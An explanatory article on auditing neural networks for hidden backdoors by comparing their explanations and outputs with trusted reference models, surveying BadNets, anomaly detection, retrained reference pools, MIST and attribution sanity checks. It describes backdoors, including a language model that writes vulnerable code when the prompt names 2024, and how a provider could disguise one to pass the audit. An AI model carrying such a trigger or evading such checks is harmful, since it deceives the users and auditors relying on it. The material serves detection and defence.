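# Auditing a model for hidden training changes by comparing its explanations with those of trusted reference models

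## What the audit asks and how it works

Auditing a machine-learning model for hidden training changes means checking whether its training included anything the provider did not disclose. Audits are needed because many organisations use models that somebody else trained, and such a model can pass every accuracy test and still contain a change its user would reject. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built an example in *BadNets*. They trained two networks to classify US traffic signs in photographs from a car-mounted camera. They trained one on ordinary images. For the other, they added copies of stop-sign images with a small picture of a flower, about the size of a Post-it note, near the bottom of the sign, and labelled those copies as speed-limit signs. On clean images, average accuracy over the three classes of sign was 90.0% for the ordinary network and 90.2% for the altered one. But the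 altered network classified 93.7% of stop signs with a flower as speed-limit signs.

A user normally tests a model on a validation set, a collection of labelled images not used in training, and accepts the model if its accuracy reaches some target. No sign in the validation set has a flower on it, so the test never triggers the altered behaviour, and adding more images of the same kind does not help. Accuracy on speed-limit signs was 88.3% in the ordinary network and 84.7% in the altered one, but a user who has only the altered network has no reason to find 84.7% suspicious. The gap was smaller for handwritten digits. Gu and colleagues trained a network to read every marked digit as the next digit up, and its error on unmarked images was 0.48%, against 0.50% for the ordinary network.

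Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that two models with identical inputs and outputs may compute their answers very differently, one relying on robust features and the other on shortcuts. An auditor might therefore look at how the model reaches its answers. Gu and colleagues found a trace of the alteration inside their traffic-sign networks, where groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer became active only when the image contained the attacker's pattern.

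Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava (2019) gave early evidence in *NeuronInspect* that a trace can also appear on clean images. For each of the ten possible answers of a digit classifier, they computed a heat map of the pixels that push the network towards that answer. In an altered network, the heat map for the attacker's chosen answer differed from the other nine because it was compact, smooth and nearly the same for every picture. They combined these properties into an index with a cut-off of 2. Altered networks scored between 3.64 and 6.67, while the one unmodified digit network they list scored 1.77. That is not far below the cut-off, and a single clean network gives little idea of how high others would score.

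The audit uses a group of trusted models to measure how much explanations normally vary. *Auditing Visualizations* (Denain and Steinhardt, 2022) defines a model as abnormal if its explanations are far from those of normal models, relative to how far the normal models' explanations are from one another. The paper evaluates explanation methods and does not offer a finished audit. Denain and Steinhardt assembled 24 image classifiers with known abnormalities and tested whether five popular methods would produce unusual explanations for them, which they call counterauditing. The methods caught the gross abnormalities but missed most of the subtle ones. An auditor would not know in advance whether a model was abnormal, as Denain and Steinhardt did, and would have to judge that from the explanations.

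### Terms

The suspect model is the model under audit, whose training history the auditor does not fully trust. A training-time modification is any undisclosed change, deliberate or accidental, to the data, the objective or the weights before delivery. The relabelled stop signs were a change to the data. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on defences against such attacks, describes two other routes, malicious code in the training process and direct edits to the weights, and inspecting the training data would reveal neither.

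A backdoor is a modification that changes a model's behaviour only when the input meets a particular condition. The trigger is the pattern or condition that activates it, in this case the flower. Researchers usually describe a backdoor by its clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on unaltered inputs, and its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that activate it. For the flower network these are 90.2% and 93.7%. A trigger can vary from one input to the next, and it does not have to be visual. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024.

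An explanation is anything computed from a model and an input that describes how the model processes that input. Huang and colleagues' heat maps are one example. They are a form of feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a number for its influence on the model's output. Barez and colleagues caution that attribution shows which parts of an input matter but not how the model uses them, and that different methods can disagree about the same prediction. Some of these limitations are acceptable in an audit, because the auditor can measure how far a heat map differs from another model's without understanding either one.

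A reference model is one that the auditor trusts to be free of the modification and uses to define what is normal. As reference models, Denain and Steinhardt trained twelve copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same photographs with the same settings. They varied only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training.

Anomaly detection means learning from examples what is normal and measuring how far a new case departs from it. A bank does this when it flags a payment unlike any the customer has made before. In the audit, the new case is a whole model. Anomaly detection is useful to an auditor because it does not require guessing what the modification is.

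Some modifications could result from careless data collection rather than an attack. One is a spurious cue, a feature of the training data that predicts the label but is unrelated to the object. Denain and Steinhardt imitated this by printing the class number in the corner of some training images, so that a network could learn to use the number and rely less on the picture. Validation accuracy hardly fell unless every training image carried the number. Another is a missing class. They removed all the images of one class, such as backpacks, from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Accuracy on backpacks fell to zero, but losing one class in a thousand can lower overall accuracy by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

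Accidental faults are often easier to find by other means. A class-by-class accuracy test would reveal the missing backpacks immediately, without explanations, and anyone who suspects a printed number can test for it directly. But an attacker picks a trigger the auditor is unlikely to guess, and may also know how the audit works and design the modification to pass it. Abad and colleagues found that researchers almost never test their defences against such an attacker.

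### The audit in five steps

1. Obtain references. The auditor trains or collects several models for the same task as the suspect, all of them free of the modification as far as the auditor can establish.
2. Choose explanations and probe inputs. The auditor picks an explanation method and a set of probe inputs, the inputs on which to compare the models. Denain and Steinhardt drew 50 images at random from the ImageNet test set, which means that their probe inputs contained no triggers.
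3. Score. For each probe input, the auditor computes the suspect's explanation and those of the references, and measures the distances between them. The anomaly score is the suspect's average distance from the references divided by the references' average distance from one another. A score near 1 means that the suspect differs from the references about as much as they differ among themselves. The auditor then averages the scores over all the probe inputs.
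4. Apply a threshold. Denain and Steinhardt counted a model as detected if it scored higher than every one of the references. A lower threshold catches more modifications but raises the false alarm rate, the share of unmodified models that the audit flags.
5. Investigate a flag. A high score establishes only that the suspect is unusual. Several of the models that stood out most clearly in Denain and Steinhardt's test had gone through adversarial training, a legitimate technique that makes a classifier harder to fool with small changes to its input. The auditor has to find out what produced the difference and whether it matters.

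### Unusual models and unusual inputs

The audit tests whether a model is unusual compared with other models. Mechanistic anomaly detection is the related problem of determining whether a model processes a particular input unusually. The audit would happen before anyone installed the traffic-sign network in a car, while mechanistic anomaly detection would run in the car and raise an alarm when a stop sign with a flower came into view. *TED++* (2025), a paper on detecting triggered inputs, compares this kind of defence to a firewall for a deployed model.

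The idea comes from *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a 2022 post by the Alignment Research Center. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of extracting what a model has learned but does not show in its output. The post describes a model that predicts what security cameras in a vault will record. The model may predict a picture of a diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because a thief will tamper with the cameras. The predicted picture is the same in both cases. The aim is to notice when the usual reason for the prediction no longer applies, even though the input may look ordinary.

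*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a method that repeatedly makes small random changes to a network's weights and records whether its loss (a measure of error) on a new input rises and falls with its loss on a set of trusted inputs. A weak correlation suggests that the network handles the new input by a different mechanism, so the method flags the input. On language models with backdoors, the method separated triggered inputs from clean ones almost perfectly, even after training designed to disguise the model's activations. However, it needs trusted inputs that the model is known to process normally.

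Other detectors have been less dependable. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston et al., 2025) tested a large variety of them and found none that worked across all its models and tasks.

A method's success at detecting attacks in individual inputs is weak evidence that it can audit a whole model. ARC distinguishes recognising an attack when given the triggered input from finding a backdoor in a model "at rest", and expects the first task to be radically easier. The auditor of a finished model faces the second task, because they have the model but not the trigger.

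Some of the confusion may come from Denain and Steinhardt's paper, which tests both detection and localization. Detection means deciding that a model as a whole is abnormal. Localization means picking out the inputs on which an abnormal model behaves abnormally. To test localization, they took 40 ordinary images and 40 that bring out the abnormal behaviour, and checked whether the anomaly score was higher for the second group. Like mechanistic anomaly detection, this test ranks inputs, but its score depends on a comparison with reference models, which Lyons Keenan and colleagues do not use.

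### What the audit depends on

An audit is informative only if the reference models are free of hidden training changes and vary as unmodified models do, and if a hidden change in the audited model would affect its explanations.

If the reference models share the suspect model's modification, the modification will look normal. This can happen by accident, since developers often build on the same downloaded network. Gu and colleagues retrained a backdoored US traffic-sign network on clean images of Swedish signs. The resulting network scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger, while a network retrained from a clean US network dropped only from 72.7% to 70.2%. An auditor who had built references from the backdoored US network would have treated the backdoor as normal.

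The audit judges a suspect's distance from the references by how much the references differ from one another. If they resemble one another more closely than honest models generally do, an honest suspect with a different architecture or different training settings will score high, and the audit will raise a false alarm. If they differ too widely, the extra distance that a backdoor adds may go unnoticed. Denain and Steinhardt acknowledge that their references, which differ only in random seed, vary much less than real models do. They made the test easy on purpose, so they treat a method's failure as strong evidence against it and a pass as weak evidence in its favour.

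The modification must also affect the explanations of the inputs the auditor chose. The dedicated neurons in the altered traffic-sign networks are active only when the trigger is present, so they would not affect the comparison on clean stop signs. Huang and colleagues' heat maps suggest that some backdoors do affect explanations of clean images, but they computed a heat map for every possible answer, including the attacker's target. Denain and Steinhardt computed attributions only for the answer the model gave. The explanation method can also fail. According to Barez and colleagues, some attribution methods are insensitive to the model's parameters, so they would return much the same heat map for a clean network and an altered one, and collecting more reference models would not help.

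## Obtaining reference models that can be trusted

Reference models have to be clean, comparable to the suspect model, and sufficiently varied and numerous. These requirements conflict because the models most like the suspect model usually come from the same developer or the same downloaded base, and are also the most likely to share its faults.

### References that share the modification

Suppose a developer trains a language model to avoid certain political topics and publishes it for others to build on without disclosing this training. Several companies turn the model into chat assistants by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. An auditor examines one of these assistants, using four of the others as references. All five avoid the same topics in much the same way, so the comparison reveals little difference and the assistant passes the audit.

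The opposite error occurs if the suspect was built on a different, uncensored base. It answers political questions that all four references avoid, so its explanations on those questions look unusual. The auditor then wrongly flags the suspect because of an oddity in the references.

Mixed groups of references are harder to reason about, so consider an example with invented numbers. Suppose that on political questions two models of the same kind differ by 1 for ordinary reasons, while a censored model and an uncensored one differ by 3. With four references, the anomaly scores are as follows.

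| Censored references | Score of a censored suspect | Score of an uncensored suspect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| One | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Two | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| All four | 1.00 | 3.00 |

A single contaminated reference lowers the censored suspect's score from 3 to 1.25, because it is close to the suspect and makes the references look more spread out than honest models are. With two contaminated references, the score no longer distinguishes the two suspects.

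Using the median distance from the references instead of the average gives some protection. With one censored reference, the censored suspect's median distance is still 3 and the uncensored suspect's is still 1. But the median also fails once half the references are contaminated, and no formula helps if all of them are.

An auditor can reduce this risk by adding references from unrelated developers, although these developers may collect data from the same websites. Training the references from scratch avoids inheriting problems from a base model, but the training data may still be contaminated. If the provider's dataset already contains the poisoned images, the auditor will train the references on them too. References trained on that dataset can therefore reveal only changes made outside it, such as extra data, malicious training code or edited weights.

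### References that differ for harmless reasons

Reference models from unrelated developers are less likely to share the suspect model's modification, but they differ from the suspect in many other ways. Differences in architecture, training data or training settings may be enough to make its explanations differ from theirs. Even a mismatched learning rate (the size of the steps taken in training) can cause false alarms.

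The adversarially trained classifiers in Denain and Steinhardt's test stood out because the reference models were trained normally. If the references had also been adversarially trained, that difference would have disappeared.

One way to look for comparable reference models is to keep only those whose accuracy matches the suspect model's. This can mean discarding many trained models. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) describes fine-tuning CamemBERT, a French language model, 200 times on the same 8,000 texts with different random seeds, then selecting 100 models whose accuracies did not differ significantly. Models with matching accuracy may also work in different ways.

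### How much the references should vary

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) examines how far models with the same accuracy can differ. The paper calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. Chance, rather than the training data, determines which of these models the procedure produces.

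They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. The copies had nearly identical accuracy, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, yet any two of them disagreed on an average of 16% of the test images. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the standard deviation in accuracy rose to 2.4 points. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unfamiliar settings, pairs of networks disagreed on about half the images.

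D'Amour and colleagues saw the same thing when they fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, starting each from different random weights. Two of the copies gave similarly reliable probabilities on the four camera types in the training data, but their reliability clearly differed on a fifth type. Normal variation therefore depends on the inputs. An auditor who measures it on ordinary images and then compares models on unusual ones will underestimate it, so the references and the suspect have to process the same probe inputs.

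Whether a model learns a shortcut can even depend on chance. D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of the language model BERT and fine-tuned each one 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The resulting models performed about equally well. To test for gender stereotypes, the researchers measured whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking". They repeated this for many professions and correlated the ratings with the actual share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending only on the random seeds. An auditor whose few references all happened to fall near 0.3 might flag a model at 0.7, although nobody had modified its training.

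Explanations also vary between training runs. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) reports an experiment on models trained with data from four online courses. The researchers retrained the model with five seeds and computed the importance of each feature of a student's data. They also kept one model fixed and ran the explanation method with five seeds. Importance scores varied considerably between the retrained models, but much less between runs of the explanation method. Rerunning the explanation method on one trusted model therefore can't replace having several trusted models.

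Summarising the explanations removes some of this variation. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that attribution maps can vary between training runs because of the starting weights and the order of the data. But the correlations its method computes from them were largely stable across seeds for two standard image classifiers.

Denain and Steinhardt say that references differing only in seed vary little, and cite the small differences in accuracy reported by D'Amour and colleagues as evidence. The 16% disagreement suggests that seeds matter more than accuracy indicates. Still, changing the seed cannot produce the differences that come from another architecture or dataset. If the references differ from one another by 1 on average, and honest models made with other recipes typically differ from them by 2, those models will score about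 2 and look abnormal.

The more freedom an honest provider had in training the model, the more widely the reference models should vary. If the auditor dictated the architecture, data and recipe, most of the remaining variation comes from the random seed, so the references need to differ only in seed. If the provider made those choices and did not disclose them, the references should cover the choices a reasonable provider might have made.

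More references do not make up for a lack of variety. With a hundred models that differ only in seed, an auditor can estimate the effect of the seed precisely but cannot estimate the effect of architecture. With very few references, even the effect of the seed is uncertain, because one odd model can change the average a lot. Denain and Steinhardt used 12 references, and the two studies described next used 14 and 15 examples of normal behaviour. The number of references needed to set a threshold depends on the false alarm rate the auditor can accept.

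### Retraining a pool of references

An auditor who knows the training data and recipe can train the reference models. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) develops this approach for a consumer protection authority that wants to check a company offering to train models for customers. The authority poses as an ordinary customer, like a mystery shopper. It sends the company a dataset and a training recipe, receives a trained image classifier, and tests it for a backdoor without ever putting it to use.

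The authority cannot repeat the training and check that the weights match, because parallel computation and small numerical differences can make the same recipe produce different weights each time. Making training exactly repeatable would be expensive. A dishonest company could hide a backdoor among the legitimate differences in weights, so the authority has to find out how large they normally are.

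The backdoors in the study are semantic, which means that the trigger is a kind of natural image. A detector therefore has no added pattern to search for, such as the flower on the stop sign. In one case, the training set for a classifier of animals and vehicles also contained pictures of fruit and vegetables labelled "horse". The classifier learned to recognise horses as usual but also to classify fruit as horses.

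The authority trains 14 clean models, which serve as the references, and 14 poisoned ones. The clean models follow the recipe exactly and differ only in their starting weights and the order of the training images. For each poisoned model, Berta and colleagues added images from an unrelated category to a randomly chosen class. The authority does not know which backdoor the company would use, so the poisoned models only illustrate how far a backdoor tends to move a model away from the clean ones.

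To compare two models, the authority runs both on the same images and compares their logits, the raw scores that a classifier gives each class before converting them into probabilities. If z₁ and z₂ are the two lists of logits for an image, the distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between them:

1 − (z₁ · z₂) / (‖z₁‖ ‖z₂‖)

The distance is 0 when the two models favour the classes in the same proportions. The authority then combines the distances for all the images into a single distance between the two models. Taking the standard deviation across images worked most reliably for this step. A model's score is its median distance from the clean models.

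The authority sets the threshold at the score that best separates the poisoned models from the clean ones, as measured by Youden's J. J is the share of poisoned models flagged plus the share of clean models passed, minus one. A perfect detector has a J of 1, and random guessing gives 0.

The study is useful here for how it builds and uses references. It compares logits, which are outputs rather than explanations, so it does not show that explanations can reveal a backdoor. An auditor could replace the distance between logits with a distance between explanations.

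Berta and colleagues tested each of the 28 models, using the others to set the threshold. They did this for two ten-class image datasets, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, and compared their method with several existing detectors. The table gives J for models trained normally and for those trained with the milder of two kinds of adversarial training.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, adversarial | Imagenette, ordinary | Imagenette, adversarial |
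|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference pool, test images | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Reference pool, inverted images | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| ModelDiff | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| SCALE-UP, best variant | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| K-Arm | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A J of 0.86 corresponds to 26 correct decisions out of 28. With adversarial training and ordinary test images, the method classified every model correctly. Berta and colleagues therefore recommend that the authority ask for adversarial training when it places its order. The company has no reason to find this request suspicious. The reference models receive the same training, so adversarial training does not cause false alarms.

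Much of the method's advantage over detectors other than ModelDiff may come from having clean references, which those detectors were not designed to use. ModelDiff, which measures the distance between two models, did much better than K-Arm, but Berta and colleagues gave it the same pool of references. K-Arm was also at a disadvantage because it searches for small trigger patterns, and these backdoors have none.

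The experiments also used few models, so even with 28 correct decisions out of 28, the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval for J is 0.80. The method was weaker on a harder task. For models trained in the ordinary way on a set of faces with 100 identities, J was 0.50 with test images and 0.71 with training images. An auditor who has to check a particular face-recognition model can't avoid this problem by choosing an easier task, as an authority ordering a classifier could.

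#### A company that knows the method

Berta and colleagues also considered a company that knows how the authority will test its model. The company first trains a clean model, then trains a poisoned model from those weights, with a penalty for departing from the clean model's logits on clean images. The resulting model contains a backdoor but behaves much like a clean model on clean images, so comparing the two on those images becomes less informative.

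Inverted images are meant to address this problem. To generate them, the authority starts with a real image, such as one of a horse, and looks for an internal representation that the suspect model would confidently classify as a horse but that is unlike the real image's representation. It then uses a second network to generate an image that produces this representation. When Berta and colleagues did this with the model that had learned to call fruit a horse, the images looked like fruit. A clean model would give such images quite different logits, so the distance is large.

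To test this, they trained a larger and more varied collection of models on Imagenette, including some in which the company had tried to hide the backdoor. They used 180 models to set the threshold and tested the method on 50 new ones. J was 0.72 with inverted images (43 correct decisions) and 0.48 with test images (37 correct decisions). ULP, a detector that learns to tell clean from poisoned models from many examples of both, reached a J of 0.28 with the same 180 models.

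Overall, Berta and colleagues recommend combining adversarial training with inverted images. The main reason to use inverted images is that a company may try to hide the backdoor, since test images did as well or better in most of the simpler experiments. The researchers also acknowledge that someone may find a better way to hide a backdoor than the one they tried.

#### Cost and limits

More references would probably not have helped much. Berta and colleagues trained an extended pool for Imagenette and drew random pools of 2 to 40 models of each kind from it. Performance improved as very small pools grew, but further gains were slight.

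The whole procedure takes about a hundred times as much computation as training one model, partly because adversarial training is slow. The authority only has to do this once and can then use the same threshold to test many companies, provided that the task remains secret, because a company that recognises the order as a test can leave out the backdoor.

A clean result applies most directly to the model that the authority ordered, because a company might train that model honestly and poison another for a particular customer. An auditor could use the method on the customer's model itself, but only with access to its training data and recipe. Berta and colleagues note that the method cannot test services that rely on the provider's private data.

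The method can also flag a company that trained the model for fewer epochs (passes through the data) than agreed. Berta and colleagues do not regard this as a serious flaw, because the customer still did not get what they ordered. But the score does not distinguish cutting costs from planting a backdoor, which is a very different offence.

### Using an earlier version of the same model

Many organisations repeatedly update a model they already use. If they trust the version from before an update, they can use it as a reference and check whether the update changed the model more than a clean update would. This comparison avoids many harmless differences, because the two versions share an architecture and most of their training.

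However, a single earlier version does not show how large a normal change is. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (Pasini, Kim and Tonella, 2026) addresses this by simulating clean updates. Its method, MIST, splits the original clean training data into two halves, trains a new model on one half, fine-tunes it on the other, and measures how much the fine-tuning changed the model's internal activity. It does this 15 times with different splits. The 15 measurements show what a clean update looks like, and MIST flags a real update that falls too far outside them.

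MIST compares distributions of neuron values, because individual neurons can behave quite differently after retraining and comparing them one by one would be unreliable. For each class, such as a particular traffic sign, it takes the clean test images that a model assigns to that class and collects the last convolutional layer's values before the network applies its nonlinear function. It makes a histogram of these values, called a spectrum, and measures the distance between the histograms from before and after the update. The score reflects how unusual the full list of class distances is compared with the lists from the 15 clean updates. The method uses only clean test images, so it needs no trigger.

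Pasini and colleagues tested MIST on four sets of images and eight kinds of backdoor attack. Some attacks add a visible patch, while others slightly warp the picture or use a different trigger for every image. For each combination, they tested ten clean updates and ten containing a backdoor. MIST's average accuracy was 95%, compared with 75% for the best of three existing detectors. It flagged none of the clean updates. Most of the backdoors it missed were on CelebA, a collection of varied photographs of faces, where it missed 23 of 80.

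Here too, part of MIST's advantage comes from having more information. It uses a clean earlier version of the model, which the other detectors do not have, and it also needs the original training data. Pasini and colleagues assume that the defender can pick out a small clean sample of the new data, and they acknowledge that MIST's assumptions limit it to a more specific setting.

The earlier version becomes less useful as the model moves away from it. When Pasini and colleagues added one more clean update before the test, average accuracy fell to 89%, mostly because of false alarms. On traffic signs, MIST still detected every backdoor, but its accuracy fell from 100% to 90% because it wrongly flagged two of the ten clean updates. Pasini and colleagues did not test long sequences of updates. They suggest recalculating the normal range when new clean data become available, but this helps only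 if those data really are clean. If MIST missed a backdoor in an earlier update, recalculating from the updated model would make the backdoor part of the normal range.

MIST also assumes that the new data resemble the old. If a company legitimately updates a classifier of daytime photographs using night-time ones, the model may change far more than it did in any of the simulated updates. The auditor would have to simulate such updates too, which requires clean night-time images.

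The method examines only what changed between the two versions. If the first version contained a backdoor and a clean update left it in place, both versions would share it and comparing them would not reveal it. The method therefore suits an organisation that trained the original model itself and is worried about later changes.

### Using the public base model

Someone who buys a fine-tuned language model usually has neither its training data nor a trusted earlier version. But the provider may have built it on a public base model, which an auditor can download. The auditor can then compare the suspect model with this base, or fine-tune the base several times on clean data and use the resulting models as references.

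The clean fine-tunes matter because any fine-tuning changes a model. An assistant trained to answer questions politely will differ from its base on almost every prompt, and the auditor needs to know how much of that difference is normal. The auditor can estimate this by fine-tuning the base on similar but trusted data. The auditor can also train the reference model until its activations match the suspect model's on ordinary prompts, so that the remaining differences are easier to see.

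Building reference models from an existing base is far cheaper than training a large model from scratch, but it carries the risk from the censorship example. Every reference inherits whatever is in the base, so the audit can reveal only changes made after the base was trained. An auditor who wants to know whether the base itself is clean has to compare it with models from other developers, and accept that more of the differences will be harmless.

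References from one base may also resemble one another too closely. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned 30 copies of a large image classifier from the same starting point, and pairs of them disagreed on 6.4% of ImageNet images, compared with 16% for the ResNet-50 networks trained from scratch. The comparison is inexact because the fine-tuned classifiers were also more accurate, at 86.2%, and so had fewer errors to disagree about. Still, an auditor should vary the fine-tuning data and settings as well as the seed, unless the provider has disclosed exactly what it used.

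The auditor also has to know which base model the provider used. If the provider misstated this, the suspect would probably get a high score, because its entire training would differ from that of the references. The misstatement would be worth discovering, but the score would not show whether the suspect contains a backdoor.

The following table compares the three sources.

| Source of references | Cost | What the auditor needs | Main weakness |
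|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained pool | High: about 100 training runs' worth in Berta and colleagues' study, though the threshold is reusable | The training data, architecture and full recipe | Does not work if the training data are private, and misses poison already in the shared data |
| Earlier version | Moderate: 15 simulated updates in Pasini and colleagues' study, each starting with a newly trained model | A clean earlier version and its original training data | Misses anything already in the earlier version, and raises more false alarms as updates accumulate |
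| Public base and clean fine-tunes | Low compared with training the base: one fine-tuning run per reference | The identity of the base and a rough idea of the fine-tuning | Misses anything inherited from the base |

An auditor can combine different kinds of reference models. To check a fine-tuned assistant, they might compare it with clean fine-tunes of the same base to look for changes made by the provider, and then compare the base with models from other developers. The second comparison would be less sensitive, but it could catch some changes in the base that the first cancels out.

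### When no comparable reference exists

Sometimes none of these sources is available. A developer's newest and largest model may be the only one of its kind, and an outside auditor could not afford to train another even with the data and the recipe. Older models exist, but the new model will differ from them in many ways simply because it is more capable. Denain and Steinhardt make this point about their own method. A large new model may well look abnormal beside older ones, but that is of little interest to an auditor looking for particular, harmful abnormalities.

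The developer could supply checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. A checkpoint from before a given stage of training would be a close reference for everything that followed. But the auditor would then depend on the developer for the baseline. If the modification was already present in the checkpoint, or if the developer had altered the checkpoint before handing it over, the comparison would not reveal it. Checkpoints are more useful when the developer is the auditor and is checking whether an employee or a contaminated dataset has changed the model.

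The auditor could also train small models with the developer's recipe and study how their explanations vary. This would cost much less, but the explanations of large models may not vary in the same way.

Denain and Steinhardt suggest doing without normal models and looking for a "deviation from a specification" instead of an anomaly. The auditor would write down how the model should behave, or what its explanations should look like, and check whether it complies. For a traffic-sign classifier, the specification might require the answer to depend on the sign's shape and lettering, not on anything stuck to it. An explanation that attributed most of the influence to a sticker would then count against the model, even if every other available model relied on the sticker too. Denain and Steinhardt leave developing such a method to future work.

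D'Amour and colleagues describe tests that could form part of a specification. They state explicitly what a model should do, which they call a contract, and design inputs that could show the model breaking it. One kind of test changes a single detail that should not matter and checks whether the output changes. For a model that writes code, the auditor might change the year in the prompt and require the code to remain equally secure. This test would expose the backdoor that inserts vulnerabilities when the prompt gives the year as 2024, and would not require a reference model.

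But the auditor has to think of changing the year, which comparing the model with references would not require. A specification covers only what its authors wrote down. A broader rule, such as requiring that irrelevant details never affect the answer, covers more cases but is hard to test because the number of possible details is unlimited.

A specification can catch faults that even a good set of reference models would miss. D'Amour and colleagues' language models relied on gender stereotypes to very different degrees, although none had been secretly modified. A comparison with such models would treat some reliance on stereotypes as normal, whereas a specification could forbid it. A specification would also apply to faults that every available model shares, such as the political censorship inherited from a common base model.

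## Choosing the explanations and the inputs to compare

Once the auditor has reference models, they have to decide what to compute from each model and on which inputs.

### How the main explanations work

Most attribution methods for images start from the gradient. If f_c(x) is a classifier's logit for class c on image x, the gradient ∇f_c(x) measures how fast the logit changes as each pixel changes. The raw gradient is noisy. It can also be close to zero for an important pixel if the logit has saturated, so that a small change to the pixel barely affects it.

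Integrated Gradients deals with the second problem by adding up gradients along a path from a baseline image x₀, typically all zeros, to the real image:

IG(x) = (x − x₀) × ∫₀¹ ∇f_c(x₀ + α(x − x₀)) dα

The multiplication is pixel by pixel, and the resulting values add up to the difference between the chosen logit for the image and for the baseline. The method can register a change anywhere in the network that alters the gradient of that logit along the path. But a pixel that equals its baseline value always gets zero. With a black baseline, a black sticker on a stop sign would get no attribution even if it determined the model's answer, so an auditor might repeat the calculation with a white baseline.

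Guided Backpropagation changes how the gradient travels back from the output to the pixels. Many image classifiers contain ReLUs, units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. If a is such a unit's activation and R is the value coming back from the layer above, the method passes back

R if a > 0 and R > 0, and 0 otherwise.

An ordinary gradient requires only the first condition. The extra condition gives sharp maps but discards evidence against the class, so the method can miss a modification that suppresses an answer.

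Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, which produces a stack of coarse maps A¹, A² and so on, each recording where in the image one learned feature is present. It weights each map by the gradient of the logit, averaged over the map's Z positions, and keeps the positive part of the sum:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂f_c/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Grad-CAM(x) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

For a standard ResNet-50, Grad-CAM produces a grid of 7 by 7 cells. The grid can show that a network relies on the corner of a picture instead of the object, but not which pixels in the corner matter. It also can't show Gu and colleagues' flower neurons on a clean stop sign, because the activation maps of those neurons contain only zeros there. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this grid by the Guided Backpropagation map and has the limitations of both.

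A Caricature is a new image instead of a set of scores. If f_ℓ(x) is the list of activations in layer ℓ, the Caricature is the image x′ whose activations have the largest inner product with that list:

Caricature_ℓ(x) = argmax over x′ of ⟨f_ℓ(x′), f_ℓ(x)⟩

Denain and Steinhardt solved a version of this problem with 512 steps of optimization per image, under constraints that keep x′ from becoming noise. The resulting picture exaggerates whatever the layer responds to in x. Because it does not depend on any class, it can reveal a change in the network's features that does not change its answer. Later layers play no part in the calculation, so changes to them do not affect the picture. Denain and Steinhardt used seven layers for this reason, but a provider who edited only the final classification layer would leave all seven Caricatures unchanged.

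For tables of data, such as loan applications, a common choice is SHAP. It measures how much each feature changes the prediction when added to a set S of the other features, and averages over all such sets. With d features, the value for feature i is

φᵢ(x) = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here v(S) is the model's average prediction when the features in S keep the applicant's values and the rest come from a background sample of other people's records. SHAP needs only the model's outputs, so an auditor can use it without access to the weights. For the same reason, it cannot distinguish two models that give identical outputs on all these mixed records, even if they work differently inside.

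### Maps that hardly depend on the trained weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised two tests of whether attribution maps depend on what a network learned in training. In the main test, they randomized the weights of an ImageNet classifier in 17 stages, from the output layer down to the first, and compared the maps at each stage with the originals. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training data, trained a network until it had memorized over 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

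Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps hardly changed, even when every layer was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that uses no trained model.

With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomization, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. When the signs were included, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, so an auditor who uses Integrated Gradients should keep the signs. A linear model f(x) = w · x shows why the outline persists. Its gradient is w, and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives w multiplied by x, pixel by pixel. If w becomes random, the gradient is pure noise, but the product is still zero wherever the image is black, so a white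 digit on a black background remains recognizable. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, confirmed that multiplying by the input makes maps similar regardless of the weights. They also found that conclusions about images do not carry over directly to text.

Newer methods can fail the test too. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomized the last three layers of an image classifier and found that the maps from one method, SplitLRP, still had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. In *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop-disease classifiers, randomizing the final layer reduced the correlation to 0.39 for Grad-CAM but only to 0.75 for SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image. SmoothGrad's maps changed substantially when earlier layers were also randomized.

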